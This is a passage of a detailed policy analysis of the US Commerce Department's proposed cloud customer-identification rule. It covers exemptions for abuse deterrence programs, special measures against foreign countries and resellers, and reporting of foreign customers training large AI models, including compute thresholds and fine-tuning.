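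Privacy law would limit what a provider could hand over. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, noted that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars providers from disclosing customer records unless an exception applies. Some exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it. For instance, 18 U.S.C. 2702 allows a provider to disclose records to protect its own rights or property. In such cases, the prospect of losing an exemption under the proposed rule would push the provider towards disclosure.

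That push could create a constitutional problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railroads could count as government searches even where federal regulations only permitted them, because the government had done so much to encourage the tests. A cloud customer might make the same argument about a provider that searched a server to keep its exemption. The argument might well fail, since the railroad regulations also overrode conflicting state laws and labor contracts and entitled the government to the results.

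The Department could have reduced the pressure by counting only how promptly and fully a provider answers valid legal demands, but providers would then have lost an incentive to volunteer useful tips.

#### The consortium

An attacker expelled by one provider can open an account with another the same day, and the second provider may not know about the expulsion. The consortium would develop ways for providers to share warning signs without exposing customer data. Companies could try these methods in a test environment run by industry or the government, and the consortium would give smaller providers tools and expertise.

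The proposed rule doesn't make clear who would set up the consortium or pay for it, or whether joining is optional. Membership is only one factor in the exemption decision, yet providers "must" document in their ADPs how they use what they learn from the consortium. If that requirement is read literally, a provider that never joined could not comply.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worked on a design in a project with the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, according to the institute's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*. Kelly and Saade (2025) published the project's recommendations in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*. The recommendations followed a year of discussions with providers and other experts, according to the institute's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service* page. The page also describes a consortium that would use techniques such as federated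 learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the resulting changes to the model. Providers could build a common detector for suspicious accounts this way without pooling their customer files, although researchers have sometimes reconstructed private data from such changes.

### What an exemption would cover

The Department described the scope of the exemption differently in three paragraphs of section 7.306, and differently again in the preamble.

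| Passage | Sections lifted for an exempt provider | Sections lifted for an exempt foreign reseller |
|---|---|---|
| 7.306(a) | The whole subpart except 7.308 (training reports) and 7.309 (enforcement) | The same |
| 7.306(b) | 7.302 (CIP) and 7.304 (certification) | 7.303 (reseller checks) and 7.304 |
| 7.306(e) | 7.302, 7.304 and 7.305 (inspections) | 7.303 and 7.304 |
| Preamble | 7.302 through 7.305 | The same |

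Paragraph (a) may describe the most that the Secretary could waive, and the later paragraphs may specify what a provider earns by having an abuse deterrence program. Even on that reading, paragraphs (b) and (e) conflict over whether the Department could inspect an exempt provider. Paragraph (a), taken alone, would also free the provider from special measures, which may be why the Department reserved the power to revoke an exemption to impose them.

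Under paragraphs (b) and (e), an exempt provider would still have to make each foreign reseller keep a CIP, unless the Secretary exempted that reseller too. Oddly, the provider would apparently no longer have to file the resellers' certification forms, because section 7.304 also contains that duty.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted a provider's exemption to cover all of its resellers. This is fairly reasonable, because the provider can often see an attack leaving one of its servers even if it doesn't know who the reseller's customer is, and its ADP would have to cover resellers' accounts anyway. The coalition also asked the Department to confirm that an ADP need only cover IaaS products. The proposed rule already suggests this, since it ties the program to IaaS accounts.

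The Secretary could also exempt a type of account or customer, such as free trials or universities. The preamble describes providers applying for these exemptions, but the procedure in paragraph (e) mentions only applications to exempt a provider or one of its foreign resellers.

An exempt provider would still have to file training reports. Each report would include the foreign customer's name, address, payment details and beneficial owners, so the provider would need this information from any foreign customer it knew to be training a covered AI model.

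### Keeping and losing an exemption

An exempt provider would have to notify the Department each year of updates to its ADP and to the ADP of any exempt foreign reseller. It would also have to report significant changes to its program and any business changes that might affect the program.

The Secretary could revoke the exemption "at any time". The proposed rule lists no grounds for revocation and gives providers no right to notice, an appeal or a grace period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) pointed out that a provider that lost its exemption would suddenly be breaking the rule because it had no CIP. The institute asked that providers first get a reasonable chance to fix their ADPs. Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for the same, along with a written explanation backed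 by evidence.

Giving providers notice before revoking an exemption would make an abuse deterrence program a safer investment and would weaken security only slightly. Quick revocation has some justification when a provider has let its program break down and attackers are moving to its service, but even then it would do little to stop them in the short term, because the provider would need months to build a customer identification program.

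### A mid-sized provider's choice

A hypothetical hosting company has 150 employees, four foreign resellers and 40,000 customers, about a third of them foreign. It already has a small team that answers abuse complaints and suspends servers.

| | With a CIP | With an ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sort all 40,000, then identify and verify about 13,000 foreign ones and their owners | Watch all 40,000 accounts for red flags |
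| Main work | Sign-up checks, document reviews and secure records | Detection tools, a larger abuse team, training and senior approval |
| Foreign resellers | Make all four keep CIPs | Oversee all four, each of which still needs a CIP or its own exemption |
| Approval | None needed before starting | The Secretary's finding, with no deadline |
| Yearly filing | Certification | Notification |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the checks are strict enough | Whether and when the exemption comes, and how long it lasts |

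Suppose the Department publishes a final rule on 1 March and gives providers a year to comply. The company spends three months writing its ADP and applies on 1 June. By December it has heard nothing. If a CIP takes at least a year to build, as one Internet Infrastructure Coalition member estimated, the company can no longer build one by the March deadline.

To be safe, the company would have to start both programs at once. If the Department then granted the exemption, the company would have wasted much of its spending on the CIP. A cautious manager would probably build only the CIP and leave the abuse team as it was. CCIA predicted that many companies would do this. The Department had presented the exemption as a way for providers to choose the less burdensome option, but it published no separate estimate of an ADP's cost.

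The Institute for Security and Technology proposed pausing the CIP deadline while a provider makes a good-faith effort to establish an ADP. If the effort failed, the provider would have a full year to build a CIP. Voci also wanted providers to have no CIP duty while an application or appeal was pending. Either change would solve the hosting company's problem, but a provider with no serious program could use an application to delay compliance. The Department could limit this by rejecting incomplete applications quickly and setting itself a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to decide the rest.

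The largest cloud companies would have a better chance of earning an exemption with an ADP, because they already do much of what one requires. Voci noted that small providers often can't afford advanced tools for analyzing logs or preventing account theft. They may also avoid looking for abuse because of the legal and reputational risk of finding it. Small providers would therefore benefit most from the consortium's help.

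### Behavior or identity as the basis for relief

Most industry groups wanted abuse deterrence to be the main approach. CCIA and ten other associations asked the Department to emphasize it over the CIP and wrote that many of their members already analyze risky behavior and stop suspicious activity. SIIA also favored a program built on cybersecurity practices. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted the ADP, rather than the CIP, to be the normal route.

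Stolen accounts are a good argument for abuse deterrence programs. The institute's project page describes a robust criminal market in cloud account credentials, often for accounts their owners no longer use. A thief who buys these credentials takes over an account whose owner may have passed every identity check. A provider that monitors behavior might notice when the dormant account suddenly becomes active.

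Some respondents to the 2021 notice opposed any exemption. The cyber order expressly allows exemptions, so their argument was about policy rather than the Department's authority. The best support for their view is that the proposed rule is also meant to help investigators obtain records of foreign customers. A provider with an excellent ADP might stop an attack within minutes and still have only a false name and an IP address to give the police. Verified details could be more useful, unless the attacker had faked or stolen them. The Department could have asked exempt providers to keep for a fixed period the account and access records they already collect, which would preserve some evidence without new identity checks.

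Commenters also disagreed with the Department about how much discretion the Secretary should have. Voci proposed that the government and industry agree on best practices, and that every provider whose ADP matched them be exempted. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the President's telecommunications advisers (NSTAC), had recommended developing best practices before considering identification requirements.

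A guaranteed exemption would remove most of the uncertainty, but its value would depend on the practices required to earn it. Voci suggested drawing on technologies that federal agencies must use, including log management, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and "zero trust" systems, which check every request for access. Apart from the logs, these mainly protect an organization from intruders, whereas an attacker who rents a server is a customer. A provider could install all of these tools and still ignore complaints about its customers, so a better standard would include how quickly it acts on credible reports and how often expelled customers return.

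ITIF wanted to reverse the scheme by giving providers with good security a broad exemption for a significant period and imposing extra duties only on those doing too little. This would spare most companies the paperwork, but the Department would first have to identify the poor performers without routine filings. It could start with public reports of attacks if it adjusted for provider size, since the largest clouds would attract many complaints even if they policed their customers well.

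## Restricting cloud accounts tied to a foreign country or person

Under the identification rules, a cloud company would still decide which verified customers to serve. Section 7.307 would let the Secretary of Commerce limit that choice by imposing special measures on accounts tied to a particular foreign country or person. US providers would have to carry out these measures or face the rule's penalties.

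### The country measure and the person measure

The country measure would cover accounts held by any foreign person located in a named "foreign jurisdiction". The Department took this term from the 2021 cyber order, where it includes countries, provinces and regions, even if other governments don't recognize their rulers. Because the measure depends on location, it would affect a Brazilian working in the targeted country but not a citizen of that country living in Brazil. An American living in the targeted country would not be a foreign person and could keep an account.

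The person measure would cover particular people who obtain US IaaS for their own attacks and particular companies that offer it to attackers, such as a hosting company that resells American servers. The Secretary would not have to show that the company knew what its customers were doing.

The proposed rule gives no examples of conditions. The Secretary might, for instance, let existing customers keep their servers but forbid new accounts, or limit how many servers one customer can rent.

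The country measure has two drafting faults, both carried over from the 2021 order. Its main clause is too narrow. The Secretary could make a finding against a country because many people there rent American servers directly for attacks, but the clause covers only countries where many people *offer* such servers to others. The next clause is too broad because it adds accounts opened "for or on behalf of a foreign person" without requiring any link to the targeted country. In the preamble, the Department wrote "such a foreign person", which is almost certainly what it meant.

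The person measure's difference from the order may matter more. Trump's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) limited the measure to accounts opened or maintained "in the United States". The Department kept that limit in the preamble but left it out of the regulatory text, so the text could also cover an account that a US provider maintains through a foreign branch.

### From a referral to a written determination

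The Secretary of Commerce could start an evaluation on the Secretary's own initiative or on a referral from another federal agency or a US provider. A provider that kept seeing attacks from one foreign reseller could therefore ask for a measure against it. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, but none of them would have a veto. The proposed rule sets no deadline for the evaluation.

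The Secretary would need "reasonable grounds" to act against a country or a person. For a country, these would be grounds to conclude that it has "any significant number" of foreign persons who obtain US IaaS for malicious activity or offer US IaaS that attackers use. For a person, they would be grounds to conclude that the person has an established "pattern of conduct" of doing either.

The Department did not define these phrases or set numerical thresholds for them. A "significant number" could be a plain count or a share of a country's customers. Three hundred attackers renting American servers would be much more alarming in a country with 400 account holders than in one with three million. A pattern might require two incidents or twenty. Some vagueness may be justified, since a published threshold would tell attackers how much abuse they could commit without triggering restrictions. But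 the Department could have said whether it would consider the size of a country's market.

The opening paragraph of section 7.307 describes a country or person that "is conducting" malicious activity, but a reseller whose customers launch attacks isn't conducting them. The later paragraph on findings is more detailed and follows the 2021 order, so it would probably prevail.

For a country, the Secretary would have to consider:

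- evidence that attackers obtained US IaaS from sellers there, including through foreign resellers
- how far the country is a source of malicious cyber activity
- whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which the two governments help each other gather evidence, and how well US officials have fared in getting information about activity that starts in or passes through the country

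For a person, the factors are:

- how far the person uses US IaaS to conduct, facilitate or promote malicious activity
- how far others use the US IaaS that the person offers for that purpose
- how far those products serve legitimate business in the country
- whether steps short of a special measure would be enough

The Secretary could consider any other relevant information too, including what the Department learns from its reviews of technology supply chains.

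The question of whether lesser steps would work appears only on the list for persons. The Secretary would therefore have to consider it before cutting off one reseller, but not before cutting off everyone in a country, which would harm far more innocent customers.

The second country factor could also mislead. ITIF pointed out that attackers consistently route their activity through intermediaries, so a country with many cheap servers may look like the source of attacks that began elsewhere. The United States has legal assistance agreements with both Russia and China, so officials' experience with a country would be more informative than the existence of an agreement. Voci wanted to exempt friendly countries from identity checks and suggested also considering whether a country has signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Secretary could also consider here.

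After finding reasonable grounds, the Secretary would have to consider a measure's likely effects before choosing it, but could impose it despite any harm. These effects include any significant competitive disadvantage for US providers, harm to legitimate business involving the country or person, and effects on national security, law enforcement investigations and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security added effects on US supply chains and serious effects on American public health or safety to the order's list.

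The Secretary would then issue an unclassified written determination summarizing the evaluation and explaining how the measure is consistent with the 2021 order. According to the preamble, the determination would appear in the Federal Register, though the regulatory text requires that only for an extension. Within ten calendar days, the Secretary would have to notify the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, but the rule gives the committees no power to block the measure.

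### When a measure would bind providers

The preamble and the regulatory text give different timetables. In the preamble, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the regulatory text, the Secretary imposes the measure as soon as the determination is published, but no provider has to comply until 180 days later. The measure expires after 365 days unless the Secretary publishes a notice finding that it is still necessary.

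If the Secretary issued and published a determination on 2 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 February under the preamble's version. Under the text, the measure would exist from 2 January, but providers would not have to comply until 1 July. Without an extension, it would lapse after 1 January 2028, having bound providers for only the last 185 of its 365 days. However, the text doesn't limit the length or number of extensions, so a measure could in practice become permanent.

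The Department's proposal would apply the 180-day delay to every measure, but the 2021 order requires it only once. Under section 2(e), the 180 days run from the date the Department issues its final customer identification rules. The industry would have that time to prepare, and afterward the Secretary could make a measure binding within days.

Six months gives attackers ample time to move. Voci wrote that attackers dismantle or abandon their infrastructure quickly, even when someone detects them. An attacker named in January would have left the servers it used long before July, and could have opened new accounts under another name. A reseller is easier to track because it has a business name and regular customers, but a dishonest one could use the six months to move those customers to a new company.

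The delay is easier to defend for a measure against a whole country, because thousands of ordinary businesses might have to move their data to another provider, and some would need months. The Department could have barred new accounts immediately and given existing customers time to leave.

The Secretary has never imposed a special measure under the 2021 order. No such measure could bind a provider until 180 days after the Department issued final identification rules, which it has not done. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in a summary based on a copy from March 2025.

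### The Treasury's power over foreign banks

The law firm Steptoe called the special measures "roughly analogous" to section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Section 311 lets the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with foreign countries, banks, accounts or types of transaction "of primary money laundering concern". The Department seems to have worked from that statute. One heading in section 7.307 refers to countries and persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern", a phrase found nowhere else in the section.

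The Treasury has used its power against a whole country. In *Imposition of Fifth Special Measure Against the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), its financial crimes office, FinCEN, prohibited US banks from opening or maintaining correspondent accounts for Iranian financial institutions. A bank holds a correspondent account with another bank to make payments through it.

Such a ban can hurt a foreign bank badly, because making payments in dollars is hard without access to an American bank. A cloud ban would have less force, because an attacker who loses a server in Virginia can rent a similar one from a European or Asian company the same day.

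The Treasury can ban correspondent accounts only by issuing a regulation, and it put the Iranian ban out for public comment in 2011, eight years before making it final. Under section 7.307, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could act without publishing a draft.

Freshfields, another law firm, also compared the 2021 order to money laundering law, but doubted that a President could create an equivalent for the cloud by executive order, especially under the sanctions power. Congress itself enacted section 311, whereas the special measures rest on the general emergency powers in IEEPA. Still, this argument is more persuasive against the identification duties than against the special measures. Presidents have often used IEEPA to stop Americans from doing business with named foreigners or whole countries, and a special measure does much the same.

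### Lost foreign business

ITIF's *ANPRM on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* (2021) was among the comments warning that special measures would drive foreign customers away from American providers. It called the authority broad and potentially intrusive, and said that foreign customers already worry about the US government getting into their systems. A special measure would not give officials access to anyone's data. But a law-abiding company could lose its servers because of where the company is located, which is perhaps a better reason than fear of intrusion to choose a provider outside the US.

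ITIF added that the timing was poor, because the United States and the European Union were negotiating a successor to Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the EU's highest court had struck down. ITIF repeated this point almost word for word in 2024, although the European Commission had already approved the successor in July 2023.

In both comments, ITIF suggested that the Secretary could put off special measures indefinitely by citing the harm to business or foreign policy. This looks correct, because the order sets no deadline for the Secretary to make a finding. But customers could not be sure that the next Secretary would show the same restraint.

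BSA accepted that a special measure might be necessary in rare circumstances. It asked the Department to make the Secretary consider two more questions first: whether the government had exhausted diplomatic efforts, and whether the measure would increase the use of foreign cloud services.

The second question belongs on the list because a measure that pushes attackers to foreign clouds could make their records harder for American investigators to get. The question about diplomacy makes more sense for a measure against a country than for one against a criminal who rents servers. A government may be able to shut down the attackers itself, but with a lone criminal there may be nobody to negotiate with.

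### No chance for the target to respond

Section 7.307 does not require the Secretary to warn a target, disclose the evidence or consider a reply. It also provides no way to ask for a measure to be removed. A hosting company wrongly blamed for attacks might first learn of the case from the Federal Register. Industry groups such as CCIA objected to the lack of notice and appeals, but mainly on behalf of American providers that might lose an exemption, and foreign targets had fewer advocates.

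The Commerce Department had better procedures for contesting a decision to draw on. The Treasury's sanctions procedures, which Commerce consulted when drafting the measures, allow a sanctioned person to ask for reconsideration. Commerce's own rules on technology supply chains give the parties 30 days to respond to an initial determination.

Some targets might have a constitutional right to respond. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an American company with Chinese owners was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order. The order had required the company to give up its wind farm projects on national security grounds. A foreigner with no presence or property in the United States would have a much weaker claim. A foreign company with its own data on a server in Virginia would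 fall somewhere in between.

The Secretary would announce the measure six months before anyone had to comply, so the Department could have let targets respond during those months without delaying the measure. The usual reason for acting without warning, that the target could destroy evidence or move its assets, hardly applies when the measure is announced that far ahead.

### Overlap with sanctions and export controls

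ITIF thought the special measures were probably unnecessary because the government can already restrict cloud exports through export controls such as the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. This overstates the reach of those controls, which apply mainly to goods, software and technology. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not in itself an export of any of these. A company on the Entity List might therefore be unable to buy an advanced chip but still able to rent time on one.

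The Department's power over technology supply chains partly overlaps with special measures, but it covers only technology linked to foreign adversaries, while a special measure could apply to a reseller in a friendly country.

Sanctions are the closest substitute for these restrictions. Under the same 2015 emergency, the Treasury can freeze the property of foreigners responsible for significant malicious cyber activity, which also bars American companies from serving them. Sanctions take effect immediately and without prior notice. In May 2025 the Treasury used this power against Funnull, a company based in the Philippines. According to the Treasury, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals who ran scam websites. The proposed measure against specific foreign persons seems designed for companies like Funnull, but it would have given the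 company another six months before taking effect.

A special measure would be more useful where sanctions are too broad. The Secretary could require extra checks on a careless reseller without freezing its bank accounts, or restrict new accounts from one region without embargoing the whole country.

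## Reporting foreign customers who train large AI models

Section 7.308 of the proposed rule would require US IaaS providers to tell the Department when a foreign person uses their computers to train a powerful AI model. Neither the provider nor the customer would need permission for the training, and the section would not let the Department stop it. The reporting requirement comes from the 2023 AI order.

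In September 2024, the Department separately proposed that developers of the most powerful models report to it themselves every quarter. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported that proposal in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

### Which transactions would count

A provider would have to report when it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. A transaction is covered if it "results or could result" in someone training a covered AI model, the rule's category for large models that might help attackers, and if a foreign person is behind it. The foreign person may deal with the provider directly, or someone else may act "for, or on behalf of" that person. "Transaction" includes any transfer of value, whether proposed or completed. The text gives four examples:

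- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign one and supplies part of the investment as credits for its own computing. It has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered AI model.
- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign one. The planned model doesn't meet the conditions, but after training starts, changes to the procedure or new findings about the model's abilities suggest that it will. The deal then becomes a covered transaction.
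- A US company trains a covered AI model for a foreign one on computers in a third company's building. The company doing the training must report, not the building's owner.

Microsoft made a deal like the one in the investment example in February 2024, when it invested in the French developer Mistral AI and agreed to supply the company with computing power for training.

The two examples in which a US company does the training seem to go beyond section 7.308(a), which places the reporting duty on "each U.S. IaaS provider". A company that trains a model for a client and hands over the result isn't obviously renting out infrastructure, because the client never gets to run its own software. If the Department wanted reports from such companies, it should have named them in the main provision.

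The words "could result" also go beyond the 2023 AI order, in which Biden asked for reports based on the customer's purpose, when a foreign person transacts with a provider "to train" a covered AI model. SIIA objected that almost any purchase of computing could lead to such training at some point, so providers would have to question nearly every customer. It asked the Department to require reports only when a foreign person's use actually results in training. Providers would then not have to speculate, but the change would also remove the words "for, or on behalf of", so a foreign developer could have an American company rent the machines for it without being reported.

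Providers would find "could result" much easier to apply if the Department had set a minimum amount of computing. An Nvidia H100 chip, a common choice for AI training in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A customer who rents a thousand of them for a year could perform at most about 3 × 10^25 operations. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the provider could rule that customer out without asking any questions.

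### A model definition without a threshold

The regulatory text contains no such number. Under Section 7.301, a covered AI model must have the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that someone could use to "aid or automate aspects of" malicious cyber activity.

A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has many uses, and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as automated hacking or helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Department did not define "technical parameters of concern".

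The malicious uses listed in the definition include finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up access, and spreading disinformation. Disinformation is an odd fit because the rule's definition of malicious cyber-enabled activity requires that computer systems be compromised, and a false news article doesn't do that.

The Department received 522 submissions on the proposed rule, including some on the model definition, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) could not identify any large model that would clearly fall outside the definition. Models that write code can already help attackers build tools, and models that only produce text or images can still generate disinformation. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's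 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also thought the definition would probably capture many language models, since most of the latest ones can write code.

The Department planned to narrow the category later by publishing technical conditions in "interpretive rules". In the preamble, it suggested that one condition might be the amount of computing used in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. CDT noted that the Department had issued no such rules by 29 April 2024, the last day for comments. Commenters therefore had to assess a duty without knowing whom it would affect. The Department still had not issued any interpretive rules when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

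The text also doesn't specify whether a model must meet the conditions to be covered. A model that meets them "shall be considered" covered, but the text doesn't exclude one that fits the general description and fails the conditions. The Department's preamble suggests that such a model would not be covered, because it calls the Secretary's future determination a "binding interpretation".

That phrase raises a legal problem. US agencies can issue interpretive rules without public comment because such rules only explain existing duties and don't have the force of law. A number that decides which companies must file reports does more than explain existing duties, so a provider facing a fine could argue that the Department should have let the public comment on the number first.

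The Department chose this approach because AI changes quickly and a threshold in the regulation itself would be slow to update. BSA complained that providers would have no predictable benchmark. The Department could have put a first threshold in the text and allowed short comment periods for later changes.

### The interim test in the 2023 AI order

Biden's order includes a test for use until the Secretary sets the conditions. Under the Federal Register text of the order, a model counts only if its training takes more than 10^26 operations and runs on a single-site cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and internal networking of over 100 gigabits per second. The proposed text does not mention this test, but the test would presumably have applied in the interim if the Department had issued a final rule while the order was in force.

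Large clusters never reach their theoretical maximum, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another. If a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 averages 40 percent, which is realistic for a large training run, the time to reach 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 per second) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster one-fifth the size takes five times as long:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10^19 per second) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

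Both customers could end up with the same model, but the provider would not have to report the customer with the smaller cluster, because that customer would not meet the cluster condition. The table adds two more cases, also at 40 percent utilization.

| Theoretical capacity per second | Length of run | Operations | Does the model meet the interim test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 at one site | Just over 29 days | Just over 10^26 | Yes |
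| 2 × 10^19 at one site | Just over 145 days | Just over 10^26 | No. The cluster is too small. |
| 6 × 10^19 at each of two sites | Just over 24 days | Just over 10^26 | Probably not. Neither site is large enough. |
| 10^20 at one site | 10 days | 3.5 × 10^25 | No. The run is too short. |

The customer with two sites would finish before the customer with one large cluster and still avoid a report. Google had already shown that this was practical when it wrote in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that developers might also divide the work among several cloud companies so no provider would see a total above the threshold.

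Biden's order was stricter for developers reporting under a different provision, section 4.2(a). They had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the cluster. An American developer would therefore have had to report the 145-day run, but a cloud provider would not have had to report a foreign customer for the same run.

The order doesn't specify how precise the operations must be, which affects the size of a qualifying cluster. The H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. A capacity of 10^20 operations per second would take about 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit precision.

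BSA asked the Department to use 10^26 operations as the threshold and didn't mention the cluster condition. This would cover the slower and the divided runs, at least where one provider supplied all the machines. BSA conceded that any such threshold would miss powerful smaller models and catch customers who use large amounts of computing for something else. Feldgoise and Dohmen also called a compute threshold imperfect but probably the best option. They wrote that if it were too low, officials would have too many models to review, and if it were too high, it would miss dangerous smaller models. The Department would also have to keep revising it, because developers have strong reasons to find ways to train with less computing.

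### Fine-tuning

The proposed rule defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on much less data. SIIA warned that including fine-tuning would make the rule's potential scope "enormous" and asked the Department to exclude it.

The order and the proposed text don't specify whether the threshold applies to all the computing that went into a model or only to the work done on the provider's machines. Suppose a Brazilian hospital downloads a free model that took its developer 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it over a weekend on eight rented chips, using less than 10^21 operations. The hospital is training a covered AI model if the developer's operations count, but is far below the threshold if they don't. The preamble's reference to computing used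 to "pre-train the model" suggests that they would count.

Excluding everything after pre-training would create a different gap, because developers now use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. The American developer xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training.

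The Department could instead have counted the operations that each customer performs on a provider's machines, at any stage of training. That would exclude the hospital and cover a very large reinforcement learning run. It would miss an attacker who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model with little computation, which may be the more realistic threat. But requiring a report for every small fine-tuning job would make that attacker hard to find among thousands of ordinary customers.

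### What a provider would know

The regulatory text takes its definition of "knowledge" from the US export control rules. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which officials can infer if a company consciously disregards facts it knows or willfully avoids learning them. Officials could treat a provider as knowing what a foreign customer plans to do with 50,000 AI chips if the provider tells its sales staff never to ask. The provider would have a much better defense if it didn't know because it locks itself out of all its customers' data for ordinary security reasons.

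The Bureau of Industry and Security used a lower standard in the preamble's discussion of penalties, where it said a provider would violate the rule by failing to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. That could include a transaction the provider missed through carelessness.

Industry groups argued that providers know very little about their customers' models. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) said that providers generally cannot see customers' workloads or evaluate their models, and that customers are very unlikely to share such confidential information. BSA added that contracts and some local laws limit providers' access to customers' data. In an earlier comment on export controls, SIIA (2024) predicted that asking providers rather than customers for details of a model would probably yield nothing.

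However, SIIA acknowledged in its comment on the proposed rule that a provider can normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. The provider can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the rental. The pattern of use may also indicate training, because a large training run usually keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, while demand on a service that answers users' questions rises and falls during the day.

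None of this shows whether the model can write malware. Providers can therefore comply with a duty based on the amount of computing, but they can comply with one based on a model's abilities only if the customer volunteers the information. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that even developers may not understand a model's abilities until they have tested it extensively or someone has caused harm with it.

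The Department asked in the preamble which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a covered AI model. Cluster size would be the obvious choice, since the provider always knows it. A presumption would also give customers a reason to tell the provider if they were using the machines for something else, such as weather forecasting.

*Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, makes a similar distinction on constitutional grounds. It argues that the government may require reports of objective measures such as processing power and training time, but that demands for subjective assessments or invasive disclosures are problematic.

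### What the report would contain

The 2023 AI order required a training report to include at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run, and let the Secretary add more. In the preamble, the Department listed only those two items and asked what else it should require, although the regulatory text already has a much longer list.

| Information | Would a provider normally have it? |
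|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and IP addresses | Mostly, if it runs a Customer Identification Program |
| Beneficial owners, including the "ultimate" owner | Only if it has asked |
| Place from which the training request originates | Partly, from IP addresses |
| Estimated number of operations | It can calculate a maximum |
| Expected start and completion dates | It knows the rental period, but perhaps not the training schedule |
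| Training practices, including the type of AI chip | It knows the chip, but little about the practices |
| How the customer protects the model's weights (its learned parameters) | Only where the customer uses the provider's security tools |
| Incidents in the last four years involving unauthorized access to weights or source code | No, unless the customer tells it |

The item on chips reads "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which is garbled but probably means the model of the main AI accelerator chips used in the run.

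The provider would have to certify that the report is "true, correct, and complete". It could hardly do so for a foreign company's history of security incidents, which the company might not have disclosed even to its investors. It would be more honest to let the provider certify those items to the best of its knowledge.

The Department could also ask for more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BSA called this power vague and overbroad. The proposed rule does not limit how often the Department could use it.

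### Deadlines and resellers

A provider would have to file within 15 calendar days of the covered transaction "occurring" or of learning that it has occurred. The proposed rule doesn't specify which date applies, but only the later one makes sense when a provider learns of a transaction months afterwards. A transaction may occur when the customer signs the contract, so some reports would arrive before the training begins. The provider would also have 15 days to answer a request for more information, and 15 days to correct a report after learning of a mistake.

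Foreign resellers would also have to report to their US provider within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The provider would then have to send the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction, even if it was discovered late.

Suppose a customer signs a contract with a reseller in Singapore on 1 March, and the reseller has no reason to suspect that the customer is training a covered AI model until 10 April. The reseller then has until 25 April to report, but the US provider's deadline was 31 March, ten days before anyone knew there was something to report. Even if the reseller finds out on 20 March, it can wait until 4 April, four days after the provider's deadline. The Department could have avoided this by giving the provider 15 days from receiving the reseller's report.

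A provider would have to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its foreign resellers comply. If it found evidence that one had not, it would have to notify the reseller and ask for written proof that the reseller had complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence showed that the problem remained, it would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances about its future conduct. The text sets no deadline for any of these steps.

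A US provider cannot easily tell a reseller that hides a training run from one that has nothing to report, but it can see how much computing each reseller rents. If a small reseller suddenly rents 20,000 connected chips for five months, the provider has a good reason to ask who is using them.

### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection to the training reports concerned the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars companies that offer computing or storage to the public from giving customer records to the government without the required legal process. CDT explained that officials need at least a subpoena for a customer's name, address and means of payment, and may need a court order for IP address records. BSA thought officials would also need a court order for details of the training run, or a warrant if those details revealed the content of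 a customer's communications.

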